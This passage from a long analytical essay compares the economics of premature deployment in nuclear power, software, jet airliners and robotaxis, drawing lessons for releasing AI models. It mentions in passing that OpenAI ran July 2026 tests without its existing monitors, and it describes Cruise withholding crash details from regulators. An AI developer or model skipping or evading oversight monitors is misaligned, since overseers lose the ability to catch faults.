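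But high repair costs do not always justify waiting. Suppose a company wants to build 50 plants with a fault that will show up only after the first has run for five years. Correcting the fault costs $2 million in a plant that is still on paper and $20 million in a finished one. If the company builds all 50 at once, it pays $882 million more for repairs than if it builds one, waits five years and then builds the other 49. But waiting loses 245 plant-years of operation, so the company should wait only if a plant earns less than $3.6 million a year, which would be very little for a large power station. With 20 such faults, the threshold rises to $72 million a year and waiting looks much better.

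### How a submarine reactor became the standard

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas or heavy water. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light water became dominant mainly because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, the makers of light-water reactors already had years of experience, and each sale gave them more.

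*Lock-in* is when people keep an early design because so much has been built on it, even if a better one exists. It can happen even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose design A costs 100 and gets 10% cheaper each time the number built doubles, while design B costs 110 and would get 20% cheaper. After four doublings, A costs 66. B would cost 45 after the same number of doublings, but nobody has built it, so it still costs 110, and each buyer who needs one power station chooses A.

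Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that light water was not the obvious choice. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. It is harder to show that the world locked in the wrong design, because nobody built the alternatives on the same scale. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose light water for Sizewell B, its last plant of the twentieth century.

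The speed at which American utilities ordered reactors is better documented. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse attracted buyers by offering complete plants at fixed prices, and lost money on them. Utilities ordered 49 reactors in 1966 and 1967, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. At the end of 1967 the country had only 15 operable reactors, averaging 180 megawatts. A typical large plant of the early 1980s had a capacity of 1,100 to 1,300 megawatts, so experience with the small early plants was a limited guide to the larger ones. By the end of 1973, utilities had ordered 218 reactors and had 42 operable ones.

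### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling before they found the problem. Nobody had clearly warned the operators in Pennsylvania. Early use of a technology can reveal its faults, which is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, but other users benefit only if someone tells them what went wrong.

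Yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration show that nuclear plant construction in America began to decline long before the accident that people often blame for ending it.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Able to operate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 80 | 7 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976–78 | 9 | 24 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 78 |
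| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 104 |

Orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. Of the 124 cancellations in the table, 53 came before the accident. Utilities had also deferred 70 reactors by the end of September 1974 because demand for electricity was weakening and capital had become expensive, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Cancellations became more frequent after the accident, rising from about 9 a year in 1974–78 to 12 a year in 1979–82. At the earlier rate, utilities would have cancelled about 37 reactors in those four years instead of 48. The accident may explain the 11 extra cancellations, though high interest rates in the early 1980s could account for some of them. The estimate is rough, because cancellations might have slowed without the accident.

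Demand seems to have mattered more. American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in ten years, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, a rate that would take 27 years to double it. These growth rates come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities had assumed the earlier growth would continue, so they had ordered far more power stations of all kinds than they needed.

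The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982, after spending about $10 billion on them. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, difficulty raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37. Utilities never named regulation as the only cause of a cancellation. They may have preferred some explanations to others, but the agency found that the fall in forecasts and the shortage of capital were real.

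Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel generating units in the same period, so weak demand cannot be the whole explanation. Nuclear plants took longer to build and cost more, and their cost was rising faster. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the cost of nuclear plants rose more than fivefold after inflation between those completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of coal plants rose about threefold.

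### Safety rules and lost working hours

A team from Harvard and MIT had already found in the mid-1970s that construction costs had risen two to three times as fast for nuclear plants as for coal plants, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued that the industry's growth helped drive up nuclear costs. If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a country with ten reactors can expect one accident every thousand years, and a country with a hundred can expect one every century. To keep the national risk the same as the country goes from ten reactors to a hundred, regulators have to make each reactor ten times safer.

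The most detailed study of the costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). It found that, across 107 American plants, the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders learn from repetition. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs the study examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

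They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72% of the increase. The other 28% came from the concrete, machinery and labour that go directly into the plant. A 1988 government cost report attributed the rise in indirect costs partly to the growing number of safety rules, which forced companies to redesign plants and redo finished work, and partly to poor planning and low morale. The split between direct and indirect costs therefore doesn't show how much of the increase safety caused.

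To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the thick steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident. Its design did not change between 1976 and 1987. Its cost rose mainly because workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour of work. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

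Some of the lost time came from new inspections and paperwork, but much of it came from bad organisation. Interviews found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours because they were waiting for materials and tools, working in overcrowded areas or waiting for crews from other trades to finish. A survey at six plants attributed 27% of unproductive time to missing materials and tools, a problem that has little to do with safety rules.

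Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering directly with construction. Safety's full share was probably larger. A newer Westinghouse design can cool itself in an emergency without operators or pumps, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick, and the researchers count that change as research and development even though it was made partly for safety. The containment building made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's direct and indirect costs in 1976 and 1987, so safety's share of the increase may be different for the rest of the plant.

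### Whether haste or regulation was to blame

Supporters of nuclear power often think instead that the early plants were good enough and that excessive regulation made later ones unaffordable. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) found that costs in seven countries were falling quickly until the late 1960s and then began to rise steeply. Lang thinks the world lost substantial benefits as a result. Some of the early fall may be misleading, however, because the American plants sold at fixed prices cost their makers more than the buyers paid.

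International comparisons offer a better test. If light-water reactors were expensive to make safe because the industry had adopted them too early, costs should have risen wherever companies built them. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that they had not risen everywhere. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear organisation, whose article *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that costs rose dramatically only in the United States. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and the costs of those plants "went through the roof".

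Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that these are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as though a plant were finished in one night. Interest adds a lot when construction is slow. Suppose a company spends $1 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays 10% interest. By the time the plant opens, it has cost about $1.35 billion if construction takes 6 years and about $1.87 billion if it takes 12, with no extra concrete or labour. Koomey and colleagues also object that the study's data were chosen selectively and include misleading figures from early demonstration reactors.

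Including interest would still leave the differences between countries unexplained. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite evidence that costs in Japan stayed stable from 1980 to 2011, though independent auditors have rarely checked the figures from East Asia. Costs also differed severalfold between American plants completed in the same year, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*. Those plants used light water and faced the same federal regulator, so neither the reactor type nor the regulator's rules can explain all of the difference. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes the Office of Technology Assessment's view that enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost and run them safely to show that the difficulties could be overcome.

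The two explanations also overlap. In its 1983 study, the Energy Information Administration wrote that 15 years of operating experience had revealed many unforeseen safety problems that regulators had not been prepared to deal with efficiently. Because so many plants had been ordered early, each discovery affected dozens that were half-built, and poor regulation and management made each correction more expensive than it had to be.

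The Shoreham plant on Long Island combined nearly all of these problems. NRRI (1980) expected it to cost at least five times its first estimate. After Three Mile Island, regulators required an approved evacuation plan before a plant could get its licence. The local county decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning. Engineers could not solve this by adding equipment to the finished plant, because the problem was its location. Shoreham got its full licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

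### Safer plants that produced more electricity

The owners of the remaining plants had a strong reason to prevent another accident anywhere in the country. Nine months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how the institute graded the plants and revealed the grades to all the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so a bad operator lost face in front of its peers. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute criticised the owner's management so severely that the company's chairman and president soon left.

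Better operation can improve both safety and output. Each unexpected shutdown forces a plant to rely on its safety systems and also loses sales. If a 1,000-megawatt plant stops for a day and electricity sells for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner loses $720,000 in sales. Careful maintenance prevents some of these shutdowns, so it can pay for itself.

The standard measure of output is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year.

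| Year | Average capacity factor | Electricity produced (billion kilowatt-hours) | Reactors able to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 58% | 255 | 69 |
| 1987 | 57% | 455 | 107 |
| 1990 | 66% | 577 | 112 |
| 2002 | 90% | 780 | 104 |

Between 1990 and 2002, American plants increased their output by 35% with eight fewer reactors. The extra electricity was about what 26 new 1,000-megawatt reactors would produce. But the capacity factor did not improve in the institute's first eight years. Owners had to shut plants down to install some of the new safety equipment. Those shutdowns may have hidden early gains, or the institute may have had little effect on output. Operators also gained experience, and some found ways to refuel faster.

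Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) provides a stronger test. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman compared changes at the sold plants with changes at the other plants over the same years, which removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry. Output rose at the sold plants. Safety did not get worse, and it improved on several measures.

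These owners earned more from every additional hour of operation, so they had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns. They still faced federal safety inspections, so the result doesn't show that profit alone would have kept the plants safe. The measures cover fairly common problems, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires. Meltdowns are too rare to compare how often they happen under the two kinds of owner.

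### The hundredfold rule in software

Software developers have also long believed that late repairs are expensive. According to a common rule, a mistake that costs $1 to fix at the start of a project costs up to $100 to fix once the product is finished. The reasoning is similar to that in the cable example. One wrong sentence in a description of what a program should do can lead to hundreds of lines of faulty code, along with tests and manuals that also need changing.

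*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to the work of the engineer Barry Boehm, especially his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm combined figures from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, when many programmers still used punched cards. The original data are no longer available. A later NASA paper listed nine "studies" in support of the rule, but only Boehm's book used measurements from several real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Boehm also found a much smaller increase in small projects, but people who repeat the rule seldom mention this.

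Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when each mistake arose, when someone fixed it and how much working time the fix took. The table shows the median working time per fix, in minutes.

| Where the mistake arose | Corrected at the first review | Corrected when parts were combined | Corrected in tests of the whole system |
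|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The team found a significant difference only for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to correct at the first review and 24 minutes when developers tested individual parts of the program. The slowest tenth of corrections did not show a hundredfold increase either. For mistakes in requirements, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes at the first review and at least 126 minutes in tests of the whole system.

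For projects like these, the results rule out a hundredfold increase in correction time, but not a two- or threefold one, which the tests could easily miss because the times varied so much. The projects were also small, typically with six people working for two months. All of them used a method that emphasises finding mistakes early, developed by the institute that employed two of the researchers. About a quarter of the corrections were simple changes to documentation.

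Most importantly, the records stop before release, so they exclude the cost of repairing a product already in use. Menzies and colleagues point out that earlier studies found steep increases even before release, and their own data contradict that finding. But people who warn against releasing AI too early are mainly worried about what happens afterwards. At a workshop some years earlier, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that, in large projects, correcting a mistake after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as correcting it early, but they did not provide the data behind those figures.

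The cost of a late correction probably depends on how much else relies on the faulty part. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about the basic structure of a large system may still be too expensive to reverse. They note that Facebook could send a new version of its whole program to its servers in 30 minutes. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it almost as easily. But a company cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, and customers may have built products that depend on the old model's behaviour.

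### Microsoft's two-month halt

In January 2002, after a series of attacks on Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft was trying to fix Windows when it was already on hundreds of millions of computers. The company trained 8,500 people to write secure code, the security manager Steve Lipner told CODE Magazine. On February 1 they stopped their other work. They listed the ways an attacker might get into each part of Windows, and every file had a developer responsible for checking it.

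The halt stopped new code for Windows .NET Server, the next version due for release (Directions on Microsoft, 2002). Managers had expected it to last 30 days, but it took nearly two months and cost at least $100 million (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). Most of the money paid for the time engineers spent not writing new code (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). A Microsoft vice president quoted by NT Compatible said the work had also delayed products. The halt lasted about four times as long as OpenAI's first pause in reinforcement learning in 2026, but it cost Microsoft less than half a percent of a year's revenue.

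Gates said within months that the expense was paying off in better products. *What security push*, a later post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, was more sceptical because serious flaws kept appearing in Windows. In July 2003, for example, Microsoft had to repair a critical flaw that the review had missed and that was also present in the new server version, released three months earlier. A few such failures don't prove that the halt was useless, since nobody knows how many flaws there would have been without it. Comparing the number of flaws found before and after wouldn't settle the matter either, because more people were searching for them each year.

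The CERIAS post cites a Microsoft employee who said that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million, though the post's author could not confirm this. At that cost, the halt would have paid for itself if it prevented about 100 major flaws over the life of the software. If we also count the losses of customers whose computers were attacked, preventing far fewer could have made it worthwhile.

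Microsoft developed a set of checks called the Security Development Lifecycle for programmers to follow while they design and write a product, and these checks, rather than such halts, became its normal way of improving security. It extended them from Windows to the rest of the company. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) reports that teams often criticised the checks when they were introduced. The company kept them anyway, which suggests its managers thought regular security work cost less than stopping thousands of engineers again.

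## How early failures affected makers of jet airliners and robotaxis

Customers who disliked Microsoft's security could not easily stop using Windows. When customers can buy something similar elsewhere, an accident may cost a company far more than the repairs. It may send customers to a more careful rival, which rewards safety, or scare them away from the technology altogether. The markets for jet airliners and robotaxis (self-driving taxis) help distinguish these outcomes because the companies in each sold roughly the same technology to the same customers.

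### Why the Comet broke up

De Havilland, a British manufacturer, put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952. It was much faster than propeller aircraft, and within months Pan American, the leading American international airline, had ordered three of a planned larger version. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. In January 1954 another broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets and made dozens of changes, mainly to guard against fire. It resumed flights ten weeks later without knowing the cause of the crash. Sixteen days after that, a third Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

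Metal fatigue caused the two 1954 accidents. A load far too small to break metal at once can still crack it if the load is applied and removed many times. A jet flies high, where the air is thin, so the pressure in its cabin has to be much higher than the pressure outside. The Comet's skin stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent, and each cycle lengthened tiny cracks until the cabin burst. Cracks grow fastest at the corners of windows and hatches, where stress concentrates. For example, if the life of the metal falls with the fourth power of the stress, a corner under twice the expected stress lasts a sixteenth as long.

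Investigators put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin split after 3,057 flights, 1,221 of them real. The aircraft lost near Elba and Naples had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

De Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue before the aircraft entered service, and the section survived about 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice the normal pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at its weakest points and unintentionally made it more resistant to cracking than the cabins the company sold. The Comet therefore fits the definition of premature deployment, although its maker had good reason to think it understood the danger.

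### Why Boeing sold more jets

A public inquiry into the Comet's failures reported in February 1955, and every other manufacturer could use its findings without suffering the same failures. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled people from Boeing and Douglas admitting that the same thing would have happened to one of them if it had not happened to the Comet first.

The redesigned Comet 4 entered service on October 4, 1958, 22 days before Pan American began flying the Boeing 707. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all kinds, while Boeing built more than 850 707s. The accidents alone may not explain Boeing's lead, because Boeing had started work on its jet in 1952, before any Comet broke up. It spent $16 million on a prototype without a committed customer and flew it in July 1954. Boeing also had experience with large jet bombers, and the US Air Force soon ordered a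 tanker based on the same prototype, which helped pay for the factory.

The 707 was also much larger, seating up to about 180 people, compared with about 80 on the Comet 4 and 40 on the original Comet. If a 707 with 140 passengers cost 50% more to fly across the Atlantic than a Comet 4 with 70, it would cost 25% less per passenger. Range mattered less at first, because both aircraft often had to refuel on the way west, but from 1959 a longer-range 707 could make the crossing without stopping.

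The Douglas DC-8 was about as large as the 707 and entered service almost a year after the Comet 4, yet Douglas sold 556 of them, nearly five times the total number of Comets. This suggests that size mattered more than an early start, and a small jet would probably have lost to the large ones even with a perfect safety record. But the accidents also deprived de Havilland of four years in which it could have sold jets with little competition. Profits from those years might have paid for a larger successor, so the accidents may have done more harm than the Comet's own sales suggest.

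Airlines still wanted jets after the accidents. In October 1955, eight months after the inquiry reported, Pan American ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 DC-8s. Among the manufacturers, the one at fault bore almost all of the loss.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sixty years later Boeing was the company that hurried. In December 2010 its European rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. Then in 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, a 1960s design, and called the result the 737 MAX.

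The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a faulty reading led MCAS to force down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed, killing 189 people. Federal regulators then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. They let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 the same fault killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. American regulators kept it on the ground for 20 months.

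The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. The two manufacturers' counts show how many airliners of all types they delivered before and after the grounding.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
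| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

The pandemic distorts the 2020 figures, but 2019 allows a fairly clean comparison. Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, and Airbus delivered only 63 more. Airbus had already sold several years of production, so an airline that cancelled its MAX order would have faced a long wait for an Airbus. Most airlines waited for the MAX instead, and Boeing stored hundreds of finished aircraft for them.

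Boeing's share might have recovered sooner without a second safety failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and regulators limited how many MAXs Boeing could build. A strike that autumn reduced deliveries further. The Cato Institute (2024) reported in June that Airbus had nearly 62% of the market for single-aisle airliners and that record numbers of travellers were changing their bookings to avoid Boeing aircraft. But airlines choose which aircraft to buy, and they returned to Boeing. In 2025 Boeing took nearly 1,200 net orders and Airbus just under 900, the first time Boeing had led since 2018.

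The prospect of a $20 billion loss should have made caution worthwhile. Boeing played down MCAS partly because it wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. Suppose the discounts would have totaled $300 million. Playing down MCAS to avoid them then made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a $20 billion disaster by less than 1.5 percentage points.

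The threat of such a loss failed to deter Boeing because the company misjudged the danger. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it ran its July 2026 tests without the monitors it already had. A large penalty makes a company more careful about dangers it knows of, but much less so about dangers its staff have dismissed. Boeing's chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits, so the penalty was also much lighter for him than for the company.

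### What a crash costs an airline

The 737 MAX was an extreme case, because most crashes do not reveal a fault in hundreds of other aircraft. Economists began to study how crashes affect airlines after the United States stopped regulating fares in 1978. The economist Nancy Rose describes the worry at the time that American airlines' good safety record might have depended on the old rules, which had limited price competition.

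In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared the number of passengers an airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would have carried otherwise. For crashes before deregulation, they found little or no loss of passengers. For later crashes, they found weak evidence of a temporary loss worth about 15% of one month's revenue, or some $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. An airline's shares lost about 1% of their value after a crash, an average of $4.5 million.

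The two amounts are hard to reconcile. An airline that loses passengers still has to fly most of its planned flights, so its profit should fall by much of the lost revenue. Investors may have doubted that passengers would stay away, or the estimate of lost demand may be too high, since the evidence for it was weak.

Either amount is small compared with the harm. Suppose a crash kills 100 people and society values preventing each death at $2 million, a plausible figure for the 1980s, so that the deaths alone cost $200 million. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point is then worth $2 million a year to society, but it protects only $45,000 a year of the airline's share value. Insurance covers most of an accident's direct costs, though insurers can raise their prices after a crash, which adds to the airline's incentive. The response of passengers and investors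 could not have kept flying safe by itself.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in share prices after accidents but concluded that these gave airlines no direct reason to be safer. They attributed the movements to investors treating airline shares as short-term bets. Fines seem to have even less effect. When the federal regulator announces a fine, even one of more than $1 million, the fined airline's share price does not measurably change, though airline shares as a group fall by a little under 0.1%.

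A crash can also help or hurt a careful competitor, depending on whether that airline offers the affected passengers an alternative. In 1998 the economists Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal found that, after a crash, shares in rivals that flew many of the same routes as the airline that crashed did better than shares in rivals that flew few of them. Some passengers apparently switched to another airline on the same route, while others flew less, which hurt airlines that could not attract the switchers.

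The economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important quality they offer. One likely reason is that passengers can't see small differences in risk, a problem that also makes AI safety hard to sell. Another may be that advertisements comparing crash records would remind people of crashes.

Boeing's shares fell 11% in the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash, about ten times the average fall for an airline. Investors had learned of a fault that might be in every MAX. A maker of AI models is more like Boeing than like an airline, because every copy of a model has the same weights.

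### Uber's fatal crash

Robotaxi companies have sold rides for only a few years, but their serious accidents have already had very different consequences. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on an employee behind the wheel, who was watching a video on a phone.

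People became more afraid of self-driving cars in general, not only Uber's. The American motoring association AAA found that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in January 2019.

The crash delayed Uber's programme and damaged trust in the company, but the programme was expensive and had no income, so it might have ended in 2020 anyway. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the crash was enough to shut it down, but the dates suggest a less direct connection. Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the death. In April 2019, Toyota and other investors put $1 billion into the programme, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber gave it up only in December 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for rides and the company needed to stop losing money.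 It handed the business to a competitor, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, is a better comparison because it competed with Waymo on the same streets. In August 2023 California regulators allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

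Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, employees tried to show officials the full video the next day, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not describe what happened after the first impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it never carried paying passengers without a driver again. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

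Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its known fines for failing to disclose the dragging came to about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with $10 billion. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise much more, and regulators base that permission partly on what a company tells them.

Three cases suggest, but cannot prove, that concealment explains why Cruise fared worse than Uber and Waymo. Uber's car killed someone, but nobody accused Uber of hiding how it happened, and the company was testing again within nine months. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the collision the same day, according to the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating. But the child had only minor injuries, while the woman in San Francisco was badly hurt, so regulators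 would probably have treated Waymo and Cruise differently even if Cruise had been candid.

Cruise's cars may also have been less safe than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 50 for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including crashes during tests with a person at the wheel. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver when it stopped. If only half of its 50 crashes happened on those miles, it had about 5 per million miles, almost four times Waymo's driverless rate. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where crashes are more common for everyone, so the real difference in safety was probably smaller. Regulators therefore had reason to worry about the cars as well as about what the company had said.

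Waymo kept its permits, and about four months later California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. Public fear did not rise. In AAA's surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. Unlike Uber's crash, Cruise's mainly hurt the company at fault.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In September it provided a record of about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone, according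 to state data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Several studies have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The main peer-reviewed one is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It compares crash rates over driverless miles with rates from police records for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, compared Waymo with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a third approach, which counts insurance claims and so does not depend on police reports. Waymo also publishes running totals.

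| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections |
| Insurers' institute | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
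| Waymo's running totals | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

All the results show an overall reduction. The independent estimate is the smallest, and it varies widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable comparison.

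Injury figures for driverless cars look better than they should because many of the cars that crash are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, against 28% of driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

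Robotaxis also add traffic. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The insurers' institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports, which puts Waymo's rate 68% lower. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it has about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is 37% below the human rate. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so the comparison favors Waymo more if a robotaxi replaces a taxi than if it replaces a private car.

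### Repairs that did not hold

The figures for human drivers in Waymo's totals leave out freeways, and so does the comparison by Teoh and colleagues. Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Most of Waymo's recent trouble with regulators has involved freeways or dangerous driving without a crash.

| Date | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Minor crashes with obstacles in the road | Recall of more than 1,200 vehicles |
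| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | Recall of more than 3,000 vehicles |
| January 2026 | Collision with a child near a school | Federal investigation |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded lanes on faster roads | Recall |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Recall |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | California freeway ban; two recalls of the whole fleet |

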